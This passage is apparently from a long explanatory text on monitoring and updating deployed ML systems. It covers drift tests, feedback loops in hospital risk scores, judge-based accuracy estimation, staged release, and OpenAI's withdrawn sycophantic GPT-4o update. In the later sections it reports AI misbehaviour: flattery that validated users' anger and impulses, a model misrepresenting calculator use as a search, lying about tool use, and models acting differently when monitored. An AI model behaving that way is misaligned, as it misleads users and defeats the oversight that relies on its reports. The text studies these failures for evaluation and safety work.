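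The company can fix this by setting the account to 17%, the failure rate that the 90/20 checker reports when true failures are at the 10% limit. To calculate that figure, the company needs to know the checker's current error rates. An alarm then indicates that true failures have exceeded the limit, but it comes later. A rise in true failures from 10% to 20% now appears as a rise from 17% to 24%, so even with a well-chosen bet, the account needs about 190 verdicts to raise the alarm instead of about 70.

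### Models that adapt while in use

Some models adjust their own weights to the inputs they receive, without labels, which can extend their useful life or ruin them. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends sequential tests to such models. The test calculates a lower limit on the average error rate so far that is valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the original error rate by more than a tolerance, which was 5 percentage points in most of the experiments. The experiments allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is rather generous.

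Without labels, the test has to infer errors from the model's uncertainty. The developer first uses 1,000 labelled cases to find the level of uncertainty that best separates wrong answers from right ones, and flags everything above it. Then

errors = flagged cases − flagged cases that are right + errors without a flag

The developer can count only the flagged cases. But if false flags have become no more common, subtracting their original share from the share of recent cases flagged gives a minimum error rate. For example, if the monitor flags 30% of recent cases, and 8% of the original cases were flagged but correct, at least 22% of recent answers are wrong. Adaptation can raise a model's confidence in all its answers, so the developer has to find a new cut-off after each update, using the same 1,000 cases.

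With heavily distorted photos, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested. It raised none on undistorted photos, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. In another experiment, Schirmer and colleagues made a model adapt so fast that it put every photo in the same class, and the monitor soon detected this. That is encouraging, because a broken model's uncertainty could easily have been useless. Uncertainty was nearly useless for methods that adapt only the last layer, and the monitor missed severe shifts until the researchers replaced it with a measure of each photo's distance from the typical member of its class.

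Confident mistakes are still the weak point. They only make the true error rate higher than the minimum, so they don't cause false alarms, but the alarm may never go off even when performance declines. Someone also needs labels to check that false flags have not become more common.

### Monitoring in practice

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues gives a picture of how organisations handle all this. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The report divides monitoring into six categories:

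| Category | Question | One of the problems reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Good labelled data is scarce, and drift is hard to detect |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Developers know little about who the users are or how the system changes their behaviour |
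| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Models may behave differently when someone is monitoring them |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not look for violations of their own terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident reports miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security a smaller share, so researchers may be neglecting what practitioners worry about. Some problems affect every category. There are no accepted standards for monitoring methods, companies have little reason to share incidents, and a business that builds on another company's model often can't see enough of it to investigate a failure. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor found an anomaly. That is perhaps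 the easiest gap to close, since a company can decide before launch what level is normal, how large a deviation matters, and who may switch the system off. The report collects problems and opinions but does not test remedies.

Rare failures can go unnoticed for months even at a company that monitors carefully. Suppose an agent that handles a company's paperwork files a false report on a government website. The government office discards the report without replying, and the company learns of the false filing two months later.

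The monitors in this section would do little to shorten those two months. They detect changes in averages, and one false report barely changes an average. Random review would probably miss it too. If one run in 100,000 does something like this, a random sample of 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of including such a run. Rare actions with outside consequences need a fixed rule, such as holding every form an agent tries to submit to an outside website until someone has reviewed it.

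### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these rules from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the current consolidated text.

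Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider if they find a risk. Solozobov objects that such rules do not define what counts as enough evidence while outcomes are still missing. For example, a bank could comply by comparing inputs every day and still miss concept drift for months.

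Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time.

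## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome used to check it

A recorded outcome is a fair check on a prediction only if nobody acted on the prediction in the meantime. Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that, under ordinary care, each of 1,000 patients has a 40% risk of readmission within a month, so about 400 would return. The hospital gives extra treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and the treatment halves their risk, so only about 200 return. The records are accurate, but the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

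A developer who recalibrates on those records lowers the score to 20%. The next 1,000 patients then fall below the treatment threshold, nobody treats them, and 400 return.

| Update | Score | Extra treatment | Patients who return, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

Every second update causes 200 avoidable readmissions. More labels or a better checker would not help, because the labels are already perfect. The error arises because the score is meant to estimate the risk without extra treatment, while the records contain the risk with it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this "naive" updating and compares it to flu vaccination. Vaccination makes flu rarer, and a new risk assessment could then suggest that nobody needs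 the vaccine.

### Three ways an action distorts the evidence

In the hospital, acting on the prediction changes the outcome. Acting on a prediction can also make it more likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a customer more interest because its model predicts a default. The higher interest then makes a default more likely.

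In other cases the action determines whether anyone sees the outcome. When a bank refuses a loan, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose the bank lends only when the predicted default rate is below 10%. If its model predicts 8% for a group that really defaults 25% of the time, the bank soon discovers the mistake from its losses. But if the model predicts 25% for a group whose real rate is 8%, the bank doesn't lend to them and so never discovers the error. Retraining therefore corrects predictions that were too optimistic but not those that were too pessimistic. Doctors face a similar problem, called verification bias, when they order biopsies mainly for patients who test positive. So do companies that review only the traffic their filters flag.

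The action can also determine where people look for evidence. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one has 11 recorded crimes and the other 10. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol records one crime. After 100 days the records stand at 111 and 10. Sending patrols in proportion to past records is less extreme but doesn't correct an imbalance, because a district with 60% of the records gets 60% of the patrols and produces about 60% of the new records. A 2018 paper by Ensign and colleagues examined such feedback loops in predictive policing. Patrols may also deter crime, which would change the outcome itself.

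The unrecorded crimes did happen, so someone could find out about them by asking residents. But the patient was treated and the borrower was refused, so a developer can only infer from other people's outcomes how the patient would have done without treatment and whether the borrower would have repaid.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they predict. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. The two are generally different.

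The hospital's score would settle if doctors responded to it more gradually. Suppose they treat a share of patients equal to twice the score, so 80% of patients at a score of 40%. Treating everyone would cut the risk by 20 points, so

new score = 40% − 20% × (2 × old score) = 40% − 0.4 × old score

Starting from 40%, the scores are 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, and they approach 28.6%. The model is then stable and perfectly calibrated, because 28.6% of patients return when doctors act on that score. But the score understates the untreated risk of 40%, so doctors treat 57% of these patients instead of 80%. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to stability in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. In their example, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and 10% with it, and a stable score of 30% leads to milder treatment than the untreated risk would justify.

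Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

ε is how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or data change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature, or how sharply it rises from its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the hospital example, β equals γ and the ratio is 0.4, as calculated above. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

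Liley and colleagues found the same division in a medical setting. Near the point where the score equals the resulting risk, if a one-point rise in the score lowers that risk by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values. A treatment threshold is the extreme case. If patients who score above 30% are treated and have a 20% readmission rate, while those who score below it are untreated and have a 40% rate, no score can match the rate it leads to.

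Thresholds are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is just below a cutoff get help and their actual chance jumps. Even without a threshold, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when predictions strongly affect outcomes. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among the models that training has produced. They prove that this mixture becomes stable if the learning method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, however people react to the predictions.

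Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest batch, is one such method for squared error. In the hospital with the 30% threshold, the score would then hover around 30%, and doctors would treat about half of the batches. No single score would fit the combined records better. The score would stop swinging in response to the effects of earlier predictions, but care would not improve, because half of the patients would still go untreated.

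Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to separate the model's influence from the rest. He assumes that

average outcome = signal + *b* × prediction

where the signal does not depend on the model and *b* is the strength of the feedback. In the gradual version of the hospital example, the signal is the untreated risk. Three consecutive scores are enough to recover it:

*b* = (30.4 − 24) / (24 − 40) = −0.4

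signal = 24 + 0.4 × 40 = 40

This method finds the untreated risk without withholding treatment from anyone, but only if nothing else changes between updates. If the untreated risk had risen to 44% before the last score, that score would be 34.4%, and the same calculation would give an untreated risk of 50% instead of 44%. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails when the signal or the feedback varies over time, but that variation is usually why a hospital wants to update its score.

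Hardt's results are more useful for positive feedback, such as when a video site promotes the videos it expects people to watch. If *b* is 1.5, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Penalizing large predictions divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so retraining converges when *b* is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, every prediction settles at twice the signal, so the videos are ranked correctly. If promotion helps some videos more than others, the ranking can still be wrong.

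### Monitoring a risk model while doctors treat patients

Treatment complicates monitoring even when nobody retrains the score. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital.

The obvious workaround is to check only the patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. But most of them had low scores, so the model's overall error rate among them is misleading. The comparison that stays valid is between untreated patients *with the same score*. A developer can ask how many untreated patients with a score of 40% had the event, and whether that share has changed. This requires one of two assumptions:

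- Among patients with the same score, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event without treatment. The developer can also match patients on other recorded facts that influenced the choice.
- Doctors may use information that nobody records, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose they recognize the sickest patients, so that untreated patients with a score of 40% have the event only 30% of the time. If the gap stays at 10 points, a rise from 30% to 36% still reveals a six-point rise in everyone's risk.

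Under the second assumption, a monitor can detect a change but cannot judge whether the score was right to begin with. We cannot confirm either assumption from the records, because they don't show what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

Feng and colleagues built a sequential test on this comparison and tried it in simulations. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50% and hardly anyone below, the test was much slower to detect a change concentrated in high-risk patients, because so few of them remained untreated. When risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, how much doctors trusted the score made little difference. The worst violation of the second assumption, in which doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the risks changed, reduced the chance of an alarm by 30%.

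Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 observations later than with a fixed model. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had restored the calibration first. The lack of an alarm is good in those cases, provided the developer keeps retraining data separate from monitoring data, as the method requires.

The researchers then applied the test to records of nausea after surgery from 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They trained a model on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring that December, counting patients who received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs as untreated. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun that May. The hospital had changed how it used the drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and infection may have affected patients' health. A version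 of the model retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm. But the model never guided anyone's care, so this tests the method on ordinary treatment decisions, not on decisions influenced by a score.

A follow-up study compared different things to monitor. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts readmission and doctors who can schedule a follow-up visit after five days. They tested three criteria, each with the doctors' own decisions and with randomized ones:

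| Criterion | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions of readmission, and of no readmission, are right often enough overall | Easy to interpret | Misses a decline in a small group |
| The same, within chosen groups | Detects a decline in those groups | Needs more data and the right groups |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any group | Usually detects a decline fastest | An alarm may only mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start |

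The comparison also included a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. Its speed was erratic across the 12 scenarios. It was the fastest when performance fell in the whole population, partly because the model already looked worse as soon as doctors used it, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios.

Randomizing the follow-up visits sped up detection when the change affected patients with a visit but slowed it when the change affected those without one. This was because doctors left to themselves scheduled few visits and so produced more data on patients without them. Feng and colleagues conclude that, in this case, monitoring for extreme risks under the doctors' own decisions is reasonable. It doesn't require randomizing or estimating how likely each patient was to get a visit, but it still assumes the records contain everything relevant that influenced the doctors.

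### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can also harm patients while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

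The numbers below are invented to illustrate their point, and there are equally many patients of each type. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
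| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved. A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But a successful model also loses calibration, as the hospital's 40% score did when treatment halved readmissions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either the doctors treat every group as before or their changes in treatment make no difference to outcomes. A developer therefore has to check whether patients do better, because neither stable nor falling accuracy shows whether they do.

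The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses a single yes/no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The experiments used artificial data.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, show how retraining could make such a prophecy permanent. In their hypothetical example, a model gives certain stem-cell transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance above 10%. Those below the limit die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Better machines might have saved them, but no one could learn this from the records. These two papers establish that the problem can arise in plausible conditions, but how often it arises in real hospitals is still unknown.

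### Recovering the missing outcomes

| Remedy | What it provides | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random group without the score | Outcomes under ordinary care | These patients lose the score's benefit |
| Random exploration | Outcomes of actions the system would normally avoid | Some loans default, and some patrols find little |
| Weighting by the probability of treatment | An estimate from existing records | Fails where almost everyone gets the treatment |
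| Outcomes the system cannot influence | A check from outside the loop | They may measure something slightly different |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose the first remedy, in which the hospital leaves a random group of patients unscored. Doctors treat these patients as they would have before the model existed, and the developer trains the next version on their outcomes. Patients who were scored but went untreated are no substitute, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

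The size of the group is a compromise. If *N* patients pass through between updates and *n* of them have no score, then

total cost = *n* × (cost of having no score) + (*N* − *n*) × (cost of errors in a score trained on *n* patients)

Suppose the loss is one unit for each patient without a score and 100/*n* units for each patient whose score was trained on *n* patients, so that a score trained on 100 patients is no better than none. With 100,000 patients, the best group size is about √(100 × 100,000), or roughly 3,200 people (3.2%). With a million patients, the best share is 1%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this method can make the total loss grow more slowly than the population. If the developer never updates the score, or updates it on treated patients, the loss grows at least in proportion to the population. The advantage is therefore greatest for large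 health systems, and a small hospital might have to leave out a large share of its patients.

With random exploration, the system occasionally takes an action it would normally avoid. A bank that refuses 10,000 applicants could lend to 100 of them at random. If 20 default, the bank loses money on those loans but can estimate that the default rate among refused applicants is about 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Police could also send some patrols to random districts.

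Weighting works like the earlier estimate of a filter's misses, but with treatment decisions that doctors have already made. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 10% untreated risk and another 1,000 have a 40% risk, and doctors leave 80% of the first group and 10% of the second untreated. The untreated patients then have 80 + 40 = 120 events among 900 people, a rate of 13%, although the untreated risk across all 2,000 is 25%. Dividing each group's events by its chance of going untreated gives

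(80 / 0.8 + 40 / 0.1) / 2,000 = 25%

Each event in the high-risk group counts ten times, so chance has a large effect on the result. The method fails completely if doctors treat every high-risk patient, which is more likely when the model is more accurate. The weights also go out of date as doctors' trust in the score changes, and the weights are wrong if doctors acted on unrecorded information.

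Checking the system against outcomes it cannot influence, where such outcomes exist, avoids these difficulties. For example, surveys of residents about crime do not depend on where the patrols went. A hospital can also run a new score for a few months before launch without showing it to doctors, though the outcomes from that period become outdated as patients and treatments change.

A cluster-randomized trial tests more broadly whether patients do better when doctors have the model. Researchers randomly choose which hospital units or teams get it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to use, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

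### The objection to withholding a score or treatment

Withholding the score from some patients to improve the model is hard to defend. Those patients get worse care now, and the benefit goes mostly to patients who come after the next update. Doctors also have a duty to the patient they are treating.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that giving every patient a score spreads the harm instead of avoiding it, because everyone eventually gets a misleading score. They add that going without a score does little harm for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care usually catches the problem. They concede that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital has to accept a worse model.

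That reply is convincing when nobody knows whether the score helps, since a randomized comparison is the normal way to find out in medicine. It is much weaker for a system like TREWS, where there is already evidence of fewer deaths. A hospital using such a system can limit randomization to patients near the treatment threshold, where doctors are least sure that treatment is worthwhile. It would learn little this way about high-risk patients and would have to rely on weighting or older data for them.

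### Models that train on their own output

A related problem arises when a language model's successor is trained on text the model generated. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models *collapse* when each generation trains on the output of the one before, with rare content disappearing first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and the next model trains on 1,000 generated texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case no later generation can learn about it.

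Gerstgrasser and colleagues found later that year that the result changes if developers keep the original data and add the generated text to it. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of new examples, which come from the previous generation's estimate, and each batch adds sampling error with variance *v*. If each new batch replaces the old one, the errors accumulate, and after 100 generations the variance is 100 × *v*. If developers keep every batch, the *k*-th batch makes up only 1/*k* of the data, so the variance is

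*v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65 × *v*

however many generations follow. Hardt reaches a similar conclusion about mixing real and generated data. Evidence from outside the model also helps. Kongsilp's shopping model improved by training on its own attempts when true outcomes determined which ones it learned from. A hospital can protect its score with records from before the model existed, but only for as long as those records still describe its patients.

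Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article does not specify the measures, so developers have to choose among remedies like those above. It is unclear whether the clause covers a score that its developer refits by hand once a year, although such a score can swing between 40% and 20% just as easily.

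## Testing an update, releasing it and rolling it back

Each time developers refit the previous section's hospital score, the new version matched the latest records, but every other version left 1,000 patients without the treatment they needed. A *release gate* is the set of tests and decisions an updated model must pass before users receive it. A gate gives little protection if it relies on the same evidence that produced the update.

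Suppose the refund company has retrained its support assistant to respect the 14-day limit. The update then goes through these steps:

| Step | What the company does | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Puts 5,000 stored questions to the new version | Faults that no question covers |
| Judging | Has a language model grade the answers | Faults the judge overlooks |
| Expert trial | Lets employees who know the policies talk to it | Rare faults |
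| Live comparison | Gives it to 1% of customers | Faults that customers like or cannot see |
| Staged release | Raises the share to 10%, 50% and 100% | Faults that only affect the last groups |
| Watch period | Follows outcomes and keeps the old version ready | Harm that appears later |
| Rollback | Brings back the old version if necessary | Whatever has already happened |

Companies that build their own models can have their staff use a model before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes testing and closely monitoring models while only the company's staff use them.

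### Estimating accuracy from an imperfect judge

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J = 0.55, and it accepts 70% of the new assistant's answers. Running the approval-rate identity backwards gives

true accuracy = (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 54.5%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

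The company knows the 95% and the 40% only from a sample that people have labelled, so those figures are uncertain too. The November 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues shows how to include this in a confidence interval. If *a* is the approval rate over *n* judged answers, *s* is the corrected accuracy, and people have labelled *g* right answers and *w* wrong ones, then

variance = [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*w* + *s*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*g*] / J²

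The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side. The paper also makes small adjustments that matter when there are few labels.

With 5,000 judged answers and a labelled sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the estimate is 54.5%, plus or minus 9.3 points. Judging a million answers would only narrow the margin to 9.0 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, mostly from the wrong answers, on which the judge is less consistent. Labelling 130 wrong answers and 70 right ones, instead of 100 of each, would cut the margin to 8.9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

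The company could also ignore the judge and have people label 200 random answers from the new assistant. That gives a margin of 6.9 points, which is narrower than the corrected judge's margin with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge is worth using. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, J has to be above about 0.71, and even then the judge helps only when the true accuracy is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

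### Prediction-powered inference

The company doesn't have to choose between the judge and the people. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judged answers with a few human labels. People label a random sample of the new assistant's answers, and the judge grades both that sample and all the other answers:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

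Suppose people accept 106 of the 200 sampled answers, or 53%. The judge accepts 68% of the same 200 and 70% of all 5,000. The sample was apparently a little harder than average, so the estimate for all 5,000 should be higher than 53%. With λ = 1, it is 53 + (70 − 68) = 55%.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. When the judge has graded very many answers, the best value is about

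λ = *s*(1 − *s*) × J / [*a*(1 − *a*)]

This is 0.65 here, which gives 54.3%. The table compares the methods when the true accuracy is 54.5% and there are 5,000 judged answers and 200 human labels.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's raw score | 70% | 1.3 points |
| Inverted identity | 54.5% | 9.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 54.5% | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 54.5% | 5.6 points |

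The raw score has the narrowest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. Using the judge through PPI++ is worth about 105 extra human labels. A useless judge does no harm with PPI++, because λ falls to zero along with J and the estimate then uses only the human labels. The inverted identity would instead divide by J, which would be close to zero.

The drawback of prediction-powered inference is that it needs labels from the version under test. Suppose the company reuses labels from an older assistant that was right only 30% of the time. The judge would have accepted 56.5% of that assistant's answers, compared with 70% of the new version's, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 30 + (70 − 56.5) = 43.5%, which is 11 points too low. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, this kind of mismatch biased prediction-powered inference but not the inverted identity, so a company that updates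 its model often may prefer the inverted identity, which lets it reuse old labels.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

Labels from an old version can safely be reused to correct the judge's scores on a new version only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose the old assistant is right 54.5% of the time and the new one 50%, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from either. The new assistant's wrong answers are more polished, so the judge accepts 55% of them instead of 40%. The judge's approval rate then rises from 70% to 75%, and correcting the new rate with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 63.6%. The update made the assistant 4.5 points worse, but it looks 5 points better in the raw scores and 9 points better after the correction. A judge that overlooks the repairs users asked for has the opposite effect,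 because it scores versions that make those repairs too low.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, from May 2026, found this problem in real data. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
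| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverted identity, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverted identity, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods favored the wrong model with high confidence. Using the same error rates across models made the mistake worse, because the correction divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ favored the right model but estimated its lead at three times the true size.

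The paper recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. But two models can pass this check even when a shared correction gives a misleading result. On maths questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When J is low or differs between versions, the company should report that it can't tell which is better and pay for more human labels.

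### Replaying real conversations

Stored test questions may also differ from what users ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that uses recent conversations instead. The company removes the old model's last reply from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count how often the new model misbehaves in these replies, for example by lying about the use of a tool. This gives a forecast that the company can check after release.

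Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the live results, and they also examined earlier releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in seven.

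Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor takes much less work than the simulation and was about as accurate overall. The simulation's forecast was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. However, it was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, which matter most for a release decision.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulated tools and the live ones, which engineers can fix. If the simulation had reproduced the live environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

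The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. It also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it does not show how users would respond to the new model over several turns. The same graders produce the forecast and the later check, so a fault they overlook would be missing from both.

### Live comparisons and staged release

In a live comparison, or A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Detecting a small change takes a lot of data. If 80% of ratings are positive, the company needs about 25,600 ratings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 79%. If users rate 2% of answers, each version must produce about 1.3 million answers to collect that many ratings.

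Many release gates let an update through unless the trial shows a statistically significant decline. This rule is easiest to pass with a small trial. With 1,000 ratings per version, a trial would miss a real fall from 80% to 77% more than 60% of the time. It is safer to choose the largest acceptable fall in advance and release the update only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

Small losses can also add up. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a loss of 0.1 points per update is far too small for any single comparison to detect, but it comes to more than three points in a week. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version from a month ago, as well as with the latest one, would reveal the decline.

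Staged release limits how many people a fault reaches before someone notices it. A first stage of 1,000 conversations will probably miss a fault that affects one in 10,000. The choice of first users also matters. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model went to a limited set of organisations first and would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A first stage like that can expose problems with office work, but it provides little evidence about how the model advises someone on a divorce. Governments may also want a say in who gets access first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

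The watch period should last at least as long as the outcomes take to arrive, which means more than nine days for the refund company.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a release gate is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

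The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that separates the effect of each change, so the new reward is only the most likely cause.

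The gate itself was not careless. It consisted of offline tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests and a small A/B test:

- The offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress.
- Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
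- The A/B test suggested that users liked the update.

None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company chose to rely on the favourable metrics despite the testers' unease.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
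| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts the rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The changed instructions were a useful stopgap, because the company could apply them faster than it could replace the model.

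### Why live approval missed the fault

A bigger A/B test would not have helped. The update had learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test therefore checked mainly whether training had succeeded in pleasing users. An invented example shows how approval can rise while the answers get worse:

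| Kind of answer | Users who approve | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Wrong and plain | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Wrong and flattering | 85% | 5% | 25% |

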